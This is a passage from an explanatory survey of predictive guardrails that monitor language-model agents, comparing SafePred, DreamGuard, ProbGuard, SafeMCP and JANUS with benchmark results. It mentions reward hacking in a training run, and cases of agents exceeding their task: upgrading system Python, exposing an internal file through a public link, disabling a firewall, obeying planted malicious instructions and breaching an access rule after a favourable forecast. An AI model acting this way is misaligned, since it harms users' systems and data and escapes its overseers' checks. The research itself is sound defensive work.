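Heath trained the agent for 1,536 steps in that run, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most settings only once. The agent may have avoided the hack because it had learned very little. Longer training could make it better at the task or bring the hack back.

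## Do predictive guardrails catch delayed harms by language-model agents?

A guardrail checks an agent's actions one at a time without changing the agent, whereas MONA changes the agent's training. Most guardrails for language-model agents evaluate only the present state and the proposed action, but since 2025 several research groups have built guardrails that also predict the action's consequences.

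Language-model agents now work on tasks long enough for an early mistake to cause harm much later. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that agents without a predictive guardrail processed an average of about 135,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per digital task, counting text again each time the agent reread it.

### An upgrade that breaks things later

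*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to set up Python for a project. The instructions did not mention a virtual environment, which would have kept the project's Python separate from the computer's own. To get the code running, the agent set out to change the computer's main Python version. That would solve the immediate problem but break package managers and important services that depended on the old version. Repairing the damage could mean reinstalling the whole system.

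Suppose an agent tries to fix a problem by upgrading a piece of software, but other software needs the old version. A reactive guardrail judges only the current state and action, so it would probably approve the upgrade as an ordinary fix. A predictive guardrail forecasts an action's consequences before allowing it, so it could predict the conflict and block the upgrade.

The upgrade is like the toy car disabling its own brakes, because the best chance to prevent the harm comes long before anyone notices it. In either case, a reactive guardrail would be enough if a rule prohibited the act itself, but the designer would need a similar rule for every other component that something else depends on.

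A guardrail can prevent some multi-step harms without forecasting them. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link that exposes it. The paper calls this a long-horizon risk, but a guardrail could wait until the agent tries to create the link and block it then. It would have to keep a record of what the agent put in the folder, just as the filter in Boxing had to count earlier hits.

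### How SafePred checks an action

SafePred guards agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Before the task, a language model turns written safety documents into a list of rules and merges any duplicates. The list also includes a general rule that every action must serve the task. The guardrail then works in a cycle:

1. The agent proposes an action.
2. A second language model, used as a world model, receives the proposal, a text description of the screen, the task, the rules, the current plan and up to seven earlier steps.
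3. This model predicts how the screen will change immediately after the action.
4. It also predicts the long-term effect on the task, such as whether the action will help, create an obstacle that nobody can undo, or lead away from the goal.
5. It lists the rules that these consequences would break, which determine a risk score.
6. If the score is no higher than a threshold, the agent carries out the action. Otherwise, the agent receives an explanation and advice, revises its plan and proposes another action, up to a set number of attempts.

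In one test, the agent was about to run a script with administrator rights. The world model predicted that the agent would answer the password prompt by typing "password". The guess would probably fail and could leave a password in the computer's logs. The action scored 0.8, above the threshold of 0.7. After receiving the advice, the agent stopped at the prompt and waited for the user.

SafePred makes both forecasts and the safety judgement in a single response, without simulating the steps in between. Chen and colleagues chose this design because errors build up in a step-by-step simulation and something unexpected can appear on the screen at any point. SafePred therefore has no definite lookahead horizon. Its long-term forecast might cover three steps or three hundred, so a designer cannot compare it with how long the system can delay an unavoidable failure.

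### SafePred's short-term and long-term results

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on the web benchmark WASP and on OS-Harm, a benchmark for computer-using agents, with GPT-4o as the agent and Qwen3-Max as the world model. They counted every WASP task as short-term, because each tests whether the agent obeys malicious instructions planted in its surroundings. They also counted similar tasks in OS-Harm as short-term.

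The other OS-Harm tasks test the agent's own mistakes. The researchers classed one as long-term if it met criteria such as making later problems harder to detect, replacing the real goal with a measure of it, creating a hidden security risk, or making human review harder. This gave 44 long-term and 56 short-term tasks. The table shows how often the agent followed the safety rules and how often it finished the task.

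| Guardrail | Long-term: followed rules | Long-term: finished | OS-Harm short-term: followed rules | OS-Harm short-term: finished | WASP: followed rules | WASP: finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2% | 22.7% | 82.1% | 21.4% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| General safety prompt | 100% | 2.3% | 91.1% | 26.8% | 77.4% | 54.8% |
| HarmonyGuard (reactive) | 93.2% | 6.8% | 92.9% | 37.5% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
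| SafePred | 100% | 25.0% | 98.2% | 42.9% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

SafePred's agent completed 11 of the 44 long-term tasks in OS-Harm, or 25%. The paper gives this rate as 35%, which is the agent's rate for all 100 tasks. It completed 35 tasks in total, and 24 of those were short-term.

SafePred's clearest gains were on short-term tasks. On the 44 long-term tasks, compliance rose from 93.2% to 100%, a difference of three tasks. A general safety prompt also achieved 100% compliance, but the agent using it finished only one task. Without the long-term forecast, SafePred's compliance fell back to about 93%. This suggests that the forecast helped, but the difference is again only three tasks.

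The criteria for a long-term task don't measure how many steps pass between an action and its harm. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks mostly test immediate violations and rarely represent delayed or cumulative harm. Their results therefore provide little evidence of how far ahead SafePred can predict harm.

Lin and colleagues later tested SafePred on SafetyDrift, a benchmark in which risk builds up over several steps. SafePred flagged 37.0% of the unsafe runs and 44.4% of the safe ones, so its warnings did not help distinguish unsafe runs from safe ones. However, Lin and colleagues were comparing it with their own guardrail, and they may not have set SafePred up as well as its developers would have.

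### Risk estimates learned from earlier runs

DreamGuard makes its forecasts with a small neural network instead of having a language model write them. The network keeps a running summary of the task as a fixed-size set of numbers and predicts how the proposed action would change that summary. One output then estimates the risk that the action will cause immediate harm, and another estimates the risk that the run is heading towards harm.

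Lin and colleagues trained the second output on runs in which they knew the first hazardous action. For a step d steps before that action, the target was

e^(−(d−1)/ρ),

up to a maximum distance, beyond which it was zero. With ρ = 5, for example, the target would be 1 one step before the hazard and about 0.37 six steps before it. DreamGuard therefore simulates only one step, but like a learned value function, it has learned from what happened later.

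DreamGuard combines the two estimates with averages from recent steps and interrupts the agent if the result is too high. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds, which is roughly 400 times faster than SafePred in the same tests.

On the SafetyDrift benchmark, DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of unsafe runs, with an average lead of 3.6 steps, and raised false alarms in 3.7% of safe runs. But its training data included other runs from the same benchmark, and the percentages are consistent with a test set of only 27 unsafe and 27 safe runs. On ASSE-Security, a benchmark it had not trained on, DreamGuard flagged 77.2% of unsafe runs, but only 34.8% before the first hazardous action.

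Predicting the next state mainly reduced DreamGuard's false alarms. Without that prediction, DreamGuard flagged almost as many unsafe runs on ASSE-Security (76.1%), but its false-alarm rate rose from 9.8% to 25.4%.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), first called Pro2Guard, estimates risk from an agent's past behavior. A designer first describes the agent's situation with yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of answers is a state. ProbGuard records several runs and counts how often the agent moves from one state to another. In one example, an agent in the kitchen with the stove off turned it on next in 31 of 184 cases.

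From these counts, ProbGuard calculates P(s), the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state if it starts in state s. P is zero in an unsafe state. In every other state,

P(s) = sum over next states s′ of p(s′ | s) × P(s′),

where p(s′ | s) is the estimated probability of moving from s to s′. If P falls below a threshold, ProbGuard stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. ProbGuard can calculate P in advance, so it only has to look up a number during the task.

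ProbGuard's calculation covers the whole future, as a reachability value function does, but it assumes that the agent will behave as usual. If an agent could easily turn off the stove but normally forgets, the state would be classed as recoverable by a value function, but ProbGuard would assign it a low probability of staying safe.

The researchers tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent.

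| Response to low P | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | none | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

With a threshold of 0.9, stopping the agent prevented nearly all unsafe runs, but the agent completed only about a tenth of its tasks. Warning it instead prevented about two thirds of the unsafe runs and preserved most of its usefulness.

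Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also tested ProbGuard on driving software that does not use a language model. With a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms and gave warnings in all seven dangerous scenarios, but three of the warnings came less than a second before the violation. With a threshold of 0.7, the earliest warning came 38.66 seconds before the violation, but ProbGuard also raised an alarm in every safe scenario, so an alarm at that setting is little evidence of danger.

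### Removing tools and forecasting the rest of a task

A guardrail can also change which actions an agent can choose from. *SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren et al., 2026) puts a guardrail on the server that supplies an agent with tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to software and data. When the agent requests a tool, a trained language model predicts the next state. If the model classifies that state as unsafe, the guardrail blocks the request. Otherwise, the request goes ahead, and the guardrail removes from the agent's next list any tools predicted to cause irreversible harm.

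For example, an agent with administrator access might disable a firewall to keep its connection. If the tool for disabling the firewall isn't on the agent's tool list, the agent can still open the one port it needs. This works like action masking, and often lets the agent continue its task instead of running into a refusal.

SafeMCP defines a state as unsafe if it is a failure or if it is irrecoverable, meaning that every available action is certain to lead to another unsafe state. (The paper takes the largest set of states that fits this definition, but that is the set of all states. The smallest set contains only failures and irrecoverable states.) SafeMCP's language model learns from examples to guess whether a state is unsafe, rather than calculating the set of unsafe states by working backwards from failure.

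On ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks with risks such as unclear instructions, SafeMCP raised GPT-4o's safety score from 0.42 to 0.99, while its usefulness score fell from 0.25 to 0.22. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safety score rose from 0.63 to 0.94, but its usefulness fell from 0.54 to 0.42. The researchers built some of the training data with tools from ToolEmu, so SafeMCP may do less well with unfamiliar tools.

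The harm score on AgentHarm, a benchmark with harmful and harmless requests, rose from 0.19 to 0.26 when the guardrail skipped the training stage on how tools change their environment. That training therefore helped, though the version without it still prevented much of the harm.

In *JANUS*, Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to summarise how the rest of a task will probably unfold, then judge whether the agent is on course to cause harm. In their example, an agent sets up graphics software that needs a particular driver, then later plans to update that driver for a different job, which would break the earlier setup. The guardrail has to recognise this conflict before the agent updates the driver.

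During training, each forecast earned the reward

(1 − λ) × similarity to what happened + λ × quality of the resulting safety judgements.

The researchers trained the model on 75,180 examples from simulated tasks, with labels from GPT-5.5. They got the best overall results with λ = 0.5.

Across four benchmarks, the average attack success rate was 39.7% without a guardrail and 7.1% with the one from Xiong and colleagues. The largest drop was on LPS-Bench, which tests planning by computer-using agents over long tasks. Xiong and colleagues also tested several versions of their guardrail on that benchmark.

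| Version of the guardrail | Attack success rate on LPS-Bench |
|---|---|
| No guardrail | 84.2% |
| Trained without forecasting | 21.1% |
| Trained with forecasting, but judges without a forecast | 16.3% |
| Full version | 7.5% |
| Receives the true future instead of a forecast | 5.3% |

Most of the improvement came without forecasting, but adding forecasts reduced the remaining attack success rate by nearly two thirds. This is stronger evidence for forecasting than SafePred's three tasks. Some failures still occurred when the guardrail was given the true future, so better forecasts alone could not have prevented them all.

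### Advice and vetoes

The developers of these guardrails mostly tested their own systems. Zhao and colleagues examined the general approach, using forecasts made in the same way as SafePred's. They compared three settings:

- With no prediction, the agent acts without a forecast.
- With prediction as advice, the agent can ask for a forecast and decide what to do with it.
- With a predictive veto, the guardrail checks each eligible action before the agent can carry it out. If it blocks one, the agent has to propose another.

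The digital tasks came from HarnessAudit, which limits the tools, files and information an agent may use, and the simulated household tasks came from IS-Bench. The same model acted as both agent and predictor. The table shows a digital safety score out of 100 and the percentage of household runs that were both safe and confirmed successes.

| Model | Digital: no prediction | Digital: advice | Digital: veto | Household: no prediction | Household: advice | Household: veto |
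|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23.0% | 24.2% | 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20.4% | 20.0% | 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28.3% | 28.9% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 27.5% | 22.0% | 26.0% |

The veto raised every model's digital safety score by 2.7 to 10.1 points. It helped only Gemini in the household tasks. It also lowered some agents' completion scores on the digital tasks. GLM's fell from 85.7 to 77.3, and GPT-5.6-Terra's fell from 89.8 to 85.2.

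Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Without prediction, Qwen's digital safety scores were 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8 in three separate baselines. When a different model made the forecasts, the veto raised Qwen's score by 3.7 points over the second baseline and 2.7 over the third. The gain was 8.3 points when Qwen made its own forecasts.

Advisory forecasts did little to improve safety. Agents asked for a forecast in 25% to 47% of digital tasks and in at most 16% of household tasks. On the digital tasks, they changed their next action after about nine in ten of the recorded forecasts, but the measured rate of corrections from unsafe to safe behaviour ranged from 0% to 20%. Some agents treated a favourable forecast as permission to go ahead. One agent filed a compliance report after receiving a zero-risk forecast for it, and the benchmark then recorded a breach of an access rule.

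The veto also raised average token use, from about 135,000 without prediction to 850,000 on digital tasks (6.3 times as much) and from about 45,000 to 141,000 on household tasks. An agent that checks every action this way uses tokens on repeated forecasts, and on new proposals whenever the guardrail blocks an action.

### Forecasting six actions ahead

Zhao and colleagues also tested seven models' forecasts separately on recorded runs. Each model received the history up to a certain point and the next proposed action, then predicted whether that action, or a particular later one, would break a safety rule. The proposed action was horizon 1, the following action was horizon 2, and so on, up to 6 for digital tasks and 3 for household tasks.

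In the paper's example, an agent inspects an internal report, drafts a public summary, publishes a version with prohibited personal details, and then acknowledges that the job is done. Only horizon 3, the publication, is labeled risky. Horizon 4, the acknowledgment, is labeled safe even though it follows the harmful publication, because each label applies to one action and not to everything up to that point.

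These horizons therefore measure something different from the lookahead horizon H of a simulating filter. Such a filter must determine whether the current action makes harm unavoidable. In the example, inspecting the report does not, because the guardrail can still block its publication two steps later. To be right at horizon 3, the model must predict both the agent's later actions and the computer's responses. A model could fail at this and still be able to stop the publication in time.

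The most important measure for safety is risk recall, the share of risky actions that a model flags. A model can have high overall accuracy but poor recall. If 10 of 100 actions are risky and a model flags only two of them, with no false alarms, its accuracy is 92% but its recall is 20%.

Several models had much lower recall beyond horizon 1, even where their accuracy stayed fairly steady. Qwen3.5-27B's recall on digital tasks was lower at every later horizon than at horizon 1 in all four versions of the test, although it did not fall steadily. The versions differed in which safety rules the model received and whether it predicted the intermediate steps. At horizon 6, with the full rules, Qwen had higher accuracy but lower recall when it predicted those steps than when it predicted the risk directly.

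The decline was not universal. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to predict agents' environments, had fairly stable recall when it predicted risk directly, and some models' results on household tasks recovered at later horizons. Still, a guardrail that works well for the next action may miss many risks that arise a few actions later.

### Trying each action first

In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues replaced the forecast with the action's real result. The guardrail ran each proposed action in a sandbox, a separate copy of the current state, then applied the available safety checks to the outcome. This setup is close to a filter with H = 1 and an exact model. The table gives digital safety and completion scores.

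| Model | Safety with forecast | Safety with sandbox | Completion with forecast | Completion with sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.1 | 84.7 | 82.4 | 78.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 74.5 | 73.8 | 77.3 | 78.6 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 72.2 | 82.4 | 88.2 | 89.7 |

The sandbox made Gemini much safer, which suggests that poor forecasts had been limiting its safety. It barely changed the safety of the other two agents, and all three still broke rules later in their tasks.

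A sandbox shows an action's immediate effects, but it cannot show whether the agent will still have a safe way to continue. The remaining violations may also have occurred because the safety checks missed some of the benchmark's rules or because the guardrail did not check every action. The experiment shows that checking single steps was not enough, but because it does not separate these causes, it does not show how many of the remaining violations a longer lookahead would have prevented.

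The researchers also altered the forecasts to test whether agents used their content. In one test, they replaced the explanation with unrelated text but kept the guardrail's verdict. Qwen's safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while its completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9. The verdict evidently protected Qwen without a useful explanation, but the explanation helped it find another way to do the task. Gemini did need the explanation for safety, since unrelated text lowered both of its scores.

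When the researchers reversed the verdicts, so that the guardrail tended to block safe actions and allow risky ones, Gemini scored a perfect 100 for safety but only 4.7 for task completion. An agent that can hardly act has few opportunities to break a rule, so a high safety score means little unless the agent also finishes its work.

### What filters in control have that guardrails lack

The guarantees in earlier sections require a model whose predictions include everything that might happen. A designer can often write such a model for a car, but what happens on a computer depends on its installed software, its other users and the websites it loads. None of the five guardrails has a model with known error limits for everything that matters to safety.

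ProbGuard comes closest to catching delayed harms. Its theory can bound the error in its probability estimates only if it records enough runs. The driving models needed 185 to 1,016 runs for the less demanding guarantee, but the researchers used 30. The bound also depends on the designer's yes-or-no facts describing the situation well enough. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues warn that a coarse description may leave out delayed effects.

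Lin and colleagues set DreamGuard's thresholds so that it would rarely raise an alarm on safe runs like those they used for calibration. This limits false alarms but not the number of harms it misses. A provably correct safety filter puts avoiding missed harms ahead of avoiding false alarms.

Guardrails also lack a complete failure set. A car's designer can list the positions that count as collisions, but a language-model agent can cause harm in too many ways to list. SafePred therefore relies on written rules that another model must interpret. Chen and colleagues attribute some of its failures to unclear rules, and warn that even an accurate forecast may not help if the rules do not define the harm clearly.

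The third missing part is a known recovery action, such as the one a predictive safety filter's terminal controller provides. When one of these guardrails raises an alarm, it usually stops the agent or leaves it to find a safer action. SafeMCP's theory shows that a safe action exists in every state outside its unsafe set, but the agent still has to find one. Stopping the agent may not help either, because a stove that a household agent has left on will stay on after ProbGuard stops the agent.

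In the study by Zhao and colleagues, one household agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The guardrail blocked the action as dangerous and advised the agent to switch off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulation did not support switching it off. When the agent proposed pouring the water again, the predicted risk was 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, so the guardrail allowed it and the run failed its safety check.

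Designers can sometimes supply a recovery action themselves. Before the Python upgrade, for example, the agent could save a complete copy of the system and test that the copy can be restored. The guardrail would then not need to predict which services the upgrade might break, as long as any damage stayed on that computer and someone noticed it.
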